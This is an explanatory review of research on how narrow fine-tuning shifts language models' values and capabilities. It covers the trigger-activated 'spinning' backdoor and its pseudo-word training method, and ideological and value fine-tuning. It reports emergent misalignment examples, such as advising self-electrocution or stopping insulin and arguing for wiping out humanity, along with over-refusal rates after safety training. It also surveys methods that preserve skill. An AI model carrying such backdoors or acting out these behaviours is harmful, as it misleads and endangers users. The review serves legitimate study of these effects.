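Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, showed that a model can slant its output and still score well on its main task. They trained summarisation, translation and text-continuation models to behave normally unless a chosen name appeared in the input, and then to write with a chosen slant, such as positive or toxic. This is a kind of backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong answer, but an article has many acceptable summaries, and a "spinned" model produces one that suits the attacker.

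The attacker may have no slanted summaries to train on, especially if the name belongs to a new product or politician. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore used a second model, which rates sentiment, as the teacher. The difficulty is that a sentiment model reads words, whereas a summariser in training produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. They connected the two with "pseudo-words". For each position in the summary, they computed

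e = Σ p(w) v(w),

where p(w) is the summariser's probability for word w and v(w) is the list of numbers that represents w inside the sentiment model. If the summariser gives "steady" a probability of 0.6 and "sluggish" 0.4, the pseudo-word is a blend of the two in those proportions. The sentiment model rates the sequence of blends, and its error passes back through them to the summariser, which then makes "steady" a little more likely. The summariser also has to keep doing well at its ordinary task.

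This raised performance on the attacker's goal by 20 to 30 percent, while the models largely kept their scores on ROUGE and BLEU, the standard measures for summaries and translations. Both count the words and phrases that an output shares with one written by a person. Neither tests whether the output is true, so a summary could leave out an awkward fact with little loss in score.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that spinning works only where a task has several valid outputs. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a slant that changed the answer would make it wrong. Their experiments measured the same tasks that the models were slanting, so the results don't show whether a stance learned on one subject affects unrelated arithmetic.

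### Ideological fine-tuning of GPT-4.1

In July 2026, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers and trained a separate copy of the model on each set, going through the data four times. For one group of sets, they wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer is that taxing capital is inefficient, and the left-leaning answer is that capital and wealth should be taxed.

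In other sets, a conservative country-music fan or a progressive listener answered questions about music. The researchers also wrote three sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. One was scientifically accurate, another was accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine, and the third, the only deliberately false set, was pseudoscience.

Training on right-leaning answers about economics also moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even taste in culture, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on balanced answers about economics moved it right by about 0.05, so some of the shift came from training on economics, regardless of slant.

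The researchers then asked each model for an opinion on eight groups or topics, such as immigrants and gay marriage, and had a judge look for extreme answers. The original GPT-4.1 gave none. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, the country-music model 51 percent and the pseudoscience model 69 percent.

Scores on GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, hardly moved in 19 of the 20 fine-tuned models. The table shows a selection:

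| Training answers | GSM8K | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 94.6 | |
| Economics, right-leaning | 94.1 | −0.5 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 94.5 | −0.1 |
| Economics, balanced | 94.8 | +0.2 |
| Music, conservative | 95.5 | +0.9 |
| Music, progressive | 93.6 | −1.0 |
| Food safety, accurate | 94.2 | −0.4 |
| Food safety, accurate with a wellness tone | 94.5 | −0.1 |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 78.4 | −16.2 |

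If the researchers used all 1,319 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.9 points, so every change but the last could be noise. The average change across the 19 models is −0.1 points.

The balanced economics models serve as matched controls. The researchers made three versions of the economics training, one in an academic tone, one in an assistant's tone and one for practical business questions. On GSM8K, the six slanted models averaged 94.3 percent and the three balanced ones 94.6. The gap of 0.3 points has a standard error of roughly 0.4, so the slant itself is unlikely to have caused a loss of more than about 1 point. This is stronger evidence than most studies of refusal provide. But it covers only one skill, and GPT-4.1 already solves nearly all of GSM8K, so the test would not reveal a modest loss on harder mathematics or on programming.

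### Why the pseudoscience model lost 16 points

The pseudoscience model solved about 214 fewer problems than the original GPT-4.1. It scored 15.8 points lower than the model trained on accurate answers to the same food questions, a gap about 12 times its standard error. Both models had the same amount of training on the same subject, so neither factor explains the gap. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the model trained on the accurate wellness answers lost nothing.

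Graham and colleagues suggest that a severe ideological shift interacts with a loss of general capability, but their own country-music model became very hostile to groups of people without getting worse at arithmetic. It scored 0.65 for extremity on 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, slightly more than the pseudoscience model's 0.63, and its GSM8K score was the joint highest of all the models.

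The model may have solved fewer problems because training on false answers damaged its arithmetic ability. A model that has learned the facts gives false answers a low probability, so training on them should produce larger gradients and change the weights more than training on accurate answers. But the training lasted only 400 steps of one example each, and the model still solved more than three quarters of the problems.

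Answer format is a less likely cause. None of the food answers ends in a clearly marked number, but training on the accurate ones, which have the same form, did no harm. Short answers did no harm either. Many of the music answers are only a sentence or two long, and the models trained on them still solved the arithmetic problems.

The evidence best fits the explanation that the model adopted a role. The pseudoscience answers it was trained on reject measurement itself. One includes the line "I trust my senses over thermometers" and a complaint that scientists fixate on specific temperatures. The model then took up this attitude across subjects. On a scale from rigorous (0) to credulous (1), its answers rose by 0.87 on weather, 0.86 on history and 0.59 on hobbies and games. It told a user who had stopped taking insulin that clear energy pathways would help the pancreas. It also suggested that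 the true death toll at Tiananmen Square might be a few dozen, although nothing in its training data concerned China.

A model in this role might answer an arithmetic problem by intuition, or comment on it without working it out. If such answers were always wrong and the model's accuracy on the other problems stayed at 94.6 percent, it would score (1 − r) × 94.6 percent, where r is the share of problems it handled this way. A score of 78.4 percent would require an r of only 0.17, or about one problem in six.

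The published scores can't confirm this, because they are only the share of right answers. Reading the 285 or so wrong answers would show whether the model miscalculated, guessed or gave no number. The researchers could also test the original model without retraining it, by putting five of the pseudoscience answers in its prompt, as they did with other training sets, and running GSM8K again. If the score fell by a similar amount, the role alone would be enough to explain the loss. They could also tell the fine-tuned model to answer as a mathematics teacher. A return to 94 percent would show that it had kept the skill.

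### Lowering a single value

The economics and music answers are slanted essays or remarks, but Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, changed a model's stance with single-digit answers. They wrote 594 statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. Three open models rated how strongly each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6.

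The researchers then lowered every rating for one value to 1, left the other ratings unchanged, and used LoRA to train the model on the altered ratings. They repeated this for each value, producing ten tuned versions of each model. On new statements, ratings of the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the others changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

The table compares each original model with the average of its ten tuned versions:

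| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 → 65.85 | 80.44 → 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 → 67.12 | 77.79 → 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 → 71.56 | 88.55 → 87.22 |

Nie and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no catastrophic loss of capability, but all six scores fell. If they used the full tests, the MMLU losses are 2.4 to 4 times the standard error of a difference between two models, so they are probably real. The GSM8K losses are within sampling error.

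The change in values may not have caused these losses. Each training answer was a single number with no explanation, and training on thousands of such answers could weaken a model whatever the numbers were. The researchers could have tested this with a control they already had, a model trained on the same prompts with its original ratings. They used that control to judge changes in behaviour, but they compared the MMLU and GSM8K scores with those of the untrained models.

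They did use the control in a text-adventure benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, where the model picks actions to complete achievements and collect points. Models trained to give achievement a low rating scored worse than the control, by 7.3 points for Qwen, 3.1 for Llama and 9.6 for Falcon. The lower scores may reflect a change in which moves the models prefer, rather than a reduced ability to find good ones.

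The evidence for that interpretation is weak for two of the three models. Falcon also lost 5.2 points and Llama 2.2 when the value being lowered was power instead of achievement, so lowering any value might cause much of the loss they showed with achievement. Only Qwen shows a clear contrast, because it gained 6.6 points when power was lowered.

### Emergent misalignment and the persona account

Emergent misalignment is a striking example of narrow training with broad effects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that researchers discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice,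 training that rewarded cheating on harmless tasks, and unusual aesthetic preferences.

According to the persona account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever character best fits the new answers. A character who writes insecure code without warning the user may also give cruel advice. Supporters of this account have found directions in the model's activations that correspond to such a character, and can strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by adding or removing those directions. Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent implied by the training examples, or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation rests on different models and data.

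The persona account implies that a model could perform worse without losing the underlying ability. If disparagement training brings out a careless or spiteful character, the model might write worse code or guess at sums it can still do, and a different prompt could restore its performance. CrowdStrike suggested an explanation of this kind for R1's less secure code. The effect it describes runs in the opposite direction from the original experiment, which started with bad code and ended with hostility.

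### Misbehaviour with and without lost skill

A model that has lost knowledge can look misaligned, because a judge may record an invented fact as a hallucination or a deception when the model no longer knows the answer. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published EMERGE, a benchmark that measures skill and misbehaviour separately. It contains 3,202 test items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abuse. It measures skill with GSM8K, IFEval (the test of instruction following) and a set of science questions.

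They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. The score for each behaviour is the rise in its rate as a share of the largest rise possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Changes in skill and in the share of coherent answers are in percentage points:

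| Model | Misalignment shift | Skill | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Misalignment and loss of skill can occur separately. The two Gemma-3 models became almost equally misaligned, but the smaller one lost 5.9 points of skill and the larger one gained 1.3. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift in behaviour and lost less than 2 points. Ministral lost the most skill and became the most misaligned. Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be lost capability.

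Coherence fell much further than skill in most of the models. Qwen3-8B's skill score rose by 1 point while its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. A developer who looked only at GSM8K and similar tests would have missed a serious decline in the model's answers to open questions. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning because it doesn't closely follow the amount of misalignment.

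The skill figures compare each model with its original version, not with the controls trained on good answers, so they include the skill loss that fine-tuning ordinarily causes. They are also averages over 13 datasets, so one very damaging set, such as the pseudoscience answers in the GPT-4.1 experiment, might not stand out. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

The benchmark also shows how much emergent misalignment depends on the model and the questions. Averaged over these eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to eight questions from the original study, but it increased discrimination, with a shift of 0.18. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after any of the training, possibly because its unusual design meant that LoRA left part of the network untouched. A developer therefore can't assume that hostile training data will make every model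 more hostile in general, or that a short test would detect it.

### Spillover between traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (October 2026) measured spillover across 24 traits, including spitefulness, honesty, sycophancy and caring about the user. They used three models, which were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They strengthened one trait at a time, using a written instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples or reinforcement learning, and then scored all 24.

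The other traits moved about a quarter as much as the trait the researchers were trying to change, with a median ratio of 0.27. If spitefulness rose by 2 units, the other traits would typically move by about half a unit on average, some up and some down. The median pools runs that changed the weights with runs that changed only the prompt, but the ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method.

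The side effects were often unwelcome. Fine-tuning the models to cooperate made them more punitive and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training them to be more spiteful also changed how they reasoned about decisions, while training them on that style of reasoning had a much smaller effect on their spitefulness.

Hunter and colleagues found that much of the change had little to do with the chosen trait. They call this part drift. To measure it, they averaged the effect on each trait of fine-tuning on all the others. They also fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral data meant to strengthen no trait in particular. For Qwen3.5-9B, some of the larger shifts were as follows:

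| Trait | Average after fine-tuning on other traits | After neutral fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Neutral training moved this model's traits about half as much as typical spillover did. The drift was also towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 24 traits. Almost any fine-tuning seems to undo part of the earlier training that made the model a helpful assistant. So if Qwen3.5-9B showed less concern for its users after being trained to disparage Taiwan, that would not show that the hostility had spread, because training it on a different trait, or on nothing in particular, would probably have had a similar effect.

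These results support only a weak form of the persona account. If training simply selected a character, different ways of strengthening a trait should have the same side effects. But the side effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42, while those of fine-tuning different models on the same data correlated at 0.71.

The 24 traits the study measured are dispositions, meaning ways a model tends to respond when several responses are possible. The researchers did not test skills such as mathematics, science or programming, so a ratio of 0.27 between traits does not show how many points, if any, a model made more spiteful would lose on GSM8K.

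### Disparagement compared with refusal

None of these studies trained one copy of a model to disparage a subject and another to refuse it, with a matched control that answered the same questions normally. The GPT-4.1 experiment comes closest, because it compared slanted answers with balanced ones, but it included no refusals. Comparing its tiny losses with the collapse of s1.1-32B after a thousand refusals would be misleading, because GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, was trained on at most 200 examples, and was tested on easier mathematics.

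A fair comparison would give several copies of one model the same questions about one subject and vary only the answers. Each copy's scores on unrelated work would then need comparing with those of a copy trained on neutral, accurate answers:

| Training answers | Effect that the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Refusing the subject |
| Accurate but disparaging | A hostile slant |
| False and disparaging | A hostile slant combined with falsehood |
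| Accurate but flattering | A slant without hostility |

Researchers would need to train a separate copy of the model on the false answers because the only large loss in the GPT-4.1 experiment followed training on falsehoods. Otherwise, they might blame hostility for damage that false statements had caused. They would also need to add neutral text to the refusals to match the token count of the longer answers.

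Reasoning models would need a further check. If the disparaging examples had empty reasoning traces, as R1's scripted answers about Taiwan did, they could teach a model to skip reasoning on other subjects, even if the answers were long and fluent. The researcher would have to train two versions of each copy, one with reasoning in the examples and one without.

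## Training methods that limit the damage

A method that prevents a loss of skill can also help show what causes the loss. If a researcher removes one possible cause, such as gradient conflict, and the model learns to refuse while keeping its skill at mathematics, that cause probably contributes to the loss. This test works only if the model learns to refuse, because a model that learned nothing would also keep its skill at mathematics.

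When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, the model barely changed. Its reasoning accuracy was 58.0 percent, compared with 57.8 before this training, its share of safe replies stayed at 38.3 percent, and five of its eight test scores were identical to the earlier ones. The researchers then used QLoRA to train on refusals that the model had restated in its own words. Safe replies rose to 98.7 percent, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2 percent. A reasoning model can therefore learn to refuse without any measurable loss on these tests.

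### Mixing in general data

OpenAI used two common remedies in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained on human preferences. In simplified form, the training maximised

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text).

The last term continues the model's training on ordinary text from pretraining while it learns the new behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares a model trained this way with one trained without the pretraining text. People preferred both models' answers to GPT-3's, but these preferences don't measure how much skill either model lost.

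*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested data mixing on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on 10,000 refusals and another on the same refusals plus 10,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a general collection. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with misleading wording. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Original | Refusals only | With general data |
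|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.47 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 75.35 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 69.93 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 53.42 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 23.57 |
| Toxic requests refused | 16.0 | 64.2 | 26.6 |

The general data, UltraFeedback, restored two scores and lowered three. It also prevented much of the refusal training from taking effect, which could explain part of the recovery. The three lower scores suggest that training on UltraFeedback itself did some harm, but the experiment did not include a copy trained on UltraFeedback alone, which would have shown how much.

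### Penalising distance from the original model

Developers usually measure the distance between two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and trained models give to answer y. Suppose the original model refuses a question 1 percent of the time and the trained model refuses it 99 percent of the time. If the trained model keeps its own ways of refusing, in the same proportions, the divergence is 4.5. If it uses one fixed sentence, to which the original gave a probability of one in a trillion, the divergence is about 27. A penalty on KL divergence therefore favours refusals in the model's own words.

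Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 600 refusals, replacing a growing share of them with the model's own rewordings. Accuracy rose from 29.0 percent with none replaced to 66.4 percent with all replaced. These figures are not very precise, since accuracy with 600 original refusals was only 16.4 percent in another of their experiments, but the gain is about three times as large as that discrepancy.

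Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a more general link between distance and forgetting. They took a small network that recognised digits and clothing and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many solutions. How much the network forgot about clothing depended almost entirely on its KL divergence from the original network on the digit task, regardless of the training method. They computed this divergence with the roles of the two models reversed. A fitted curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in this experiment, and 71 percent in language models trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use.

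The researchers also tested whether the distance was a cause of forgetting. They worked out which correct labels were closest to the small network's original output and trained the network on those. It forgot less than it had under reinforcement learning, which had itself caused less forgetting than the other ordinary method.

The link is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost skill across several models, methods and datasets. A linear relationship of that strength explains only about 27 percent of the variation in lost skill, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

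Training a model to refuse moves it away from the original model, so a distance penalty can also weaken the refusals. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning without a penalty to make models safe, but the models lost general ability. Adding a penalty preserved that ability but left the models much less safe.

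*SafeSteer* (2026) steers a model's activations to create a safer teacher, then trains the model to match that teacher only at the few tokens that matter for safety. The training used 100 harmful examples and no general data, and the paper reports minimal losses on five tests of general ability.

### LoRA

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on DirectRefusal, the dataset that did so much damage in the Safety Tax experiment. They compared five passes of full fine-tuning with ten passes of LoRA, mostly at rank 1. After each pass, they measured the models' safety and their accuracy on AIME, GPQA and programming tests.

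Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight losses for the 14B model in programming and the 8B model on AIME. Both methods used the same refusals with the same six-word thought, so the damage depends on how the training changes the weights as well as on the examples.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the damage to the number of directions in which the weights change. In the 14B model, full fine-tuning changed most weight matrices in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, although earlier research suggests that a single direction can control refusal. They illustrate this with a linear model whose weights already solve a base task perfectly. The inputs for a new task contain faint noise in the directions that the base task uses, and the correct answers don't depend on this noise. Full training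 therefore teaches the model to ignore those directions, which erases its ability to do the base task.

LoRA fits the new task first, because that lowers the loss most. If the new task needs rank r₀ and LoRA has rank r, only the spare r − r₀ directions can erase anything. The loss on the base task is then at most about

C(r − r₀)/D,

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the base task and D is roughly the number of directions over which that task is spread. With three spare directions, the limit is 0.19C if D is 15.5 and 0.025C if D is 118.5. LoRA should therefore protect a complex skill better than a simple one. The theory also assumes that the two tasks use inputs at right angles to each other. This is more plausible for refusals and algebra than for Taiwan's politics and Taiwan's history.

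As the theory predicts, LoRA did not preserve skill well when the researchers trained a small instruction-following model that doesn't write reasoning traces. Likewise, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, refusal training cut Qwen's IFEval score from 64.33 to 51.39 with LoRA but only to 57.30 with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA runs there used a learning rate a hundred times higher, which may explain the larger loss.

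LoRA may have helped the reasoning models because it changed their outputs less, rather than because its updates are low-rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the rank of the gradients nor the size of the weight changes consistently predicted forgetting. One test would be to fully fine-tune the same model with much smaller steps until it is as safe as the LoRA-trained one.

### Gradient projection in OGPSA

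Projection blocks gradient conflict more directly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduces a version called OGPSA, short for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. PCGrad adjusts the gradients of every task and only when they conflict, whereas OGPSA changes only the safety gradient and removes agreement as well as conflict. It works as follows:

1. Choose a few examples of each skill to protect, and compute the gradient of the model's loss on each skill. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of factually accurate ones, which give gradients g₁ and g₂.
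2. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1. The first is u₁ = g₁/|g₁|. For the second, compute v₂ = g₂ − (g₂ · u₁)u₁ and divide it by its length to get u₂. If v₂ is almost zero, discard it. The matrix U has the remaining directions as its columns.
3. Compute the gradient g of the safety loss and replace it with g − U(Uᵀg). The product Uᵀg measures how far g points along each protected direction, and the subtraction removes those parts.
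4. Take a training step with the new gradient. Recompute U every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning or every 5 steps in DPO, because the protected gradients change as the weights move.

Take a model with three weights, where g₁ is (3, 4, 0) and g₂ is (3, 4, 2). Then u₁ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Since g₂ · u₁ is 5, v₂ is (0, 0, 2) and u₂ is (0, 0, 1). If the safety gradient g is (5, −10, 15), its components along the two directions are −5 and 15, so the projected gradient is

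(5, −10, 15) + 5(0.6, 0.8, 0) − 15(0, 0, 1) = (8, −6, 0).

This is at right angles to both g₁ and g₂. A step of size 0.01 has these first-order effects:

| Loss | Ordinary step | Projected step |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | +0.25 | 0 |
| Accurate answers | −0.05 | 0 |
| Safety | −3.5 | −1.0 |

The projection prevents the damage to helpfulness, but it also removes a small improvement in accuracy and makes the model learn the safe behaviour more slowly.

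### What the average gain contains

The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO to two models. OGPSA raised what they call the average gain from 33.98 to 42.74 percent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.74 to 32.98 percent on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. This is the mean percentage change from the original model across four safety tests and six ability tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it.

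Qwen's refusals of toxic WildChat requests rose from 16 to 63.6 percent with OGPSA. This 297.5 percent increase accounts for about 30 of the 42.74 points. Most of the improvement over plain training comes from SimpleQA, where Qwen scored 0.53 percent after plain training and 3.03 percent with OGPSA. This difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for 15.8 points, more than the total improvement of 13.2 points.

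Separate averages of the published scores are easier to interpret. Merging means averaging the weights of the original and trained models:

| Training | Qwen ability | Qwen safety | Llama ability | Llama safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 62.7 |
| Plain | 51.8 | 88.4 | 43.1 | 79.7 |
| LoRA | 42.9 | 89.2 | 32.8 | 80.1 |
| Merging | 54.5 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 72.7 |
| General data | 54.1 | 73.7 | 48.0 | 69.2 |
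| OGPSA | 55.0 | 87.8 | 47.9 | 80.0 |

OGPSA cut Qwen's loss of ability from 5.1 points to 1.9 and Llama's from 6.3 to 1.4, while both models stayed about as safe as after plain training. Merging and mixing in general data preserved about as much ability but lost much of the safety. In one comparison, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, longer than plain training (1 hour 49 minutes) but shorter than mixing in general data (4 hours 5 minutes).

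These results are good evidence that interference between gradients caused part of the loss. OGPSA removes at most two directions from a gradient with billions of dimensions. Removing two random directions would barely change the gradient, so the effect must depend on which directions OGPSA removes. When the researchers computed U only once during supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 58.04 on IFEval, hardly better than the 57.30 from plain training. When they updated U regularly, it scored 63.03.

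It is less clear which skill each direction protects. When the researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 school arithmetic problems, the SimpleQA score still recovered from 0.79 to 3.44 percent, even though arithmetic solutions contain none of the facts in SimpleQA. One possible explanation is that refusal training had made Qwen decline factual questions, and any set of ordinary answers protects its tendency to answer. Counting refusals on SimpleQA would test this.

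OGPSA had little effect on math performance. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored 89.61 percent on GSM8K without OGPSA and 90.83 percent with it, a difference of about one standard error. The paper lists no GSM8K score for the original model, so there may have been no loss for OGPSA to prevent.

### NSPO and SAVeR²

Niu and colleagues protect a model's internal signals instead of its losses. Their method is called NSPO. They ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming through the original model and recorded the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K. If a layer has weights W and the training changes them by Δ, then ΔK = 0 implies

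(W + Δ)K = WK.

The layer's output on those examples stays the same, so the next layer receives the same input. If every layer meets this condition, the model's answers to the sampled examples cannot change, however large Δ is. To approximate the condition, NSPO finds the directions in which the sampled inputs have almost no component (eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005) and confines the weight changes to them.

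The samples contain far more tokens than a layer has inputs, so few directions are completely unused and the guarantee is only approximate. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because the training had fewer directions left to use.

NSPO reduced the share of HarmBench requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered harmfully from 13.8 percent to 0.5 percent. The model's GSM8K score went from 81.65 to 81.96 and its LiveCodeBench score from 24.07 to 24.05. The largest loss for either model was 2.9 points, on Llama's instruction-following test. The same reinforcement learning without the projection or a distance penalty caused a substantial loss of ability, so the constraint probably prevented such a loss with NSPO. The researchers' t-SNE plots also suggest that the weights moved further with NSPO than without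 it, although t-SNE distorts distances. If they did move further, the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with data mixing. It trains a reasoning model on safety and reasoning tasks together. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient, as PCGrad does, but leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged. With a reasoning gradient of (3, 4, 0), the safety gradient in the three-weight example would become (8, −6, 15). OGPSA would also remove the 15 to protect the second skill. *SAVeR²* also selects the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the projection removes less of that gradient.

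The three methods constrain training in different ways. The last column gives the change in the average ability score from the original model, in percentage points:

| Method | What it tries to keep fixed | Protected material | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Losses on sampled skills | 400 examples | Qwen −1.9, Llama −1.4 |
| NSPO | Each layer's output on sampled text | 1,000 examples | Qwen +0.2, Llama −0.6 |
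| SAVeR² | Reasoning loss, when gradients conflict | Reasoning tasks in the training mix | 1.5B +1.5, 7B −0.7, 14B +0.5 |

The figures don't rank the methods, because each study used different models, training data and tests.

In SAVeR², training on reasoning tasks may have offset a loss of reasoning skill caused by the safety training. The paper's theory defines the harm from a safety step relative to a step on reasoning data alone, but its experiments compare the finished models with the original ones. A model trained only on the reasoning tasks might have scored higher still.

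When the researchers removed the projection from the 7B model, its MATH500 score fell from 93.06 to 90.60 and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 33.73 to 32.53, which appears to be a loss of two problems out of 166. Both drops are within sampling error, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the projection from that of the mixed data. In the largest experiment, on the 671B version of R1, the MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. If the researchers used the full MMLU test, that small loss is probably real.

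### Where the guarantees stop

OGPSA and SAVeR² guarantee only that a step does no harm to first order. Curvature can still raise the protected loss over many steps, as it did in the two-weight model. Sun and colleagues limit this harm to at most

(L/2) Σ ηₜ² |dₜ|²,

where ηₜ is the size of step t, dₜ is the combined gradient and L is the greatest curvature along the path. If dₜ keeps the same length, twice as many steps of half the size cover the same distance and halve the limit. But nobody knows L for a large language model, so the formula can't predict how many points a model might lose. Optimisers such as Adam can also turn a projected gradient back towards a protected direction.

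The guarantees also cover only the skills in the sample, so a sample of arithmetic and Python problems may leave chemistry or Portuguese unprotected. Protecting a skill does not prevent over-refusal either. When trained without harmless requests, Sun and colleagues' 7B model refused 48 percent of such requests on average across three tests, compared with 5 percent for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced the rate, but only to 22 percent.

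All of these studies trained models to refuse many kinds of harmful request. Nobody has applied the projections to a single suppressed subject such as Taiwan, where the expected loss in mathematics is a few points at most. A projection could therefore prevent only a small loss, and a study would need several runs and a large test to detect any benefit.

Projection might be more useful for protecting answers to questions about Taiwan's rivers or Hong Kong's history. The reference set would need to include such questions, similar to the trigger-matched examples that reduced over-refusal. Protecting these answers could also make the suppression harder to learn, because the questions' gradients and internal signals probably overlap heavily with those of the questions the developer wants the model to refuse.
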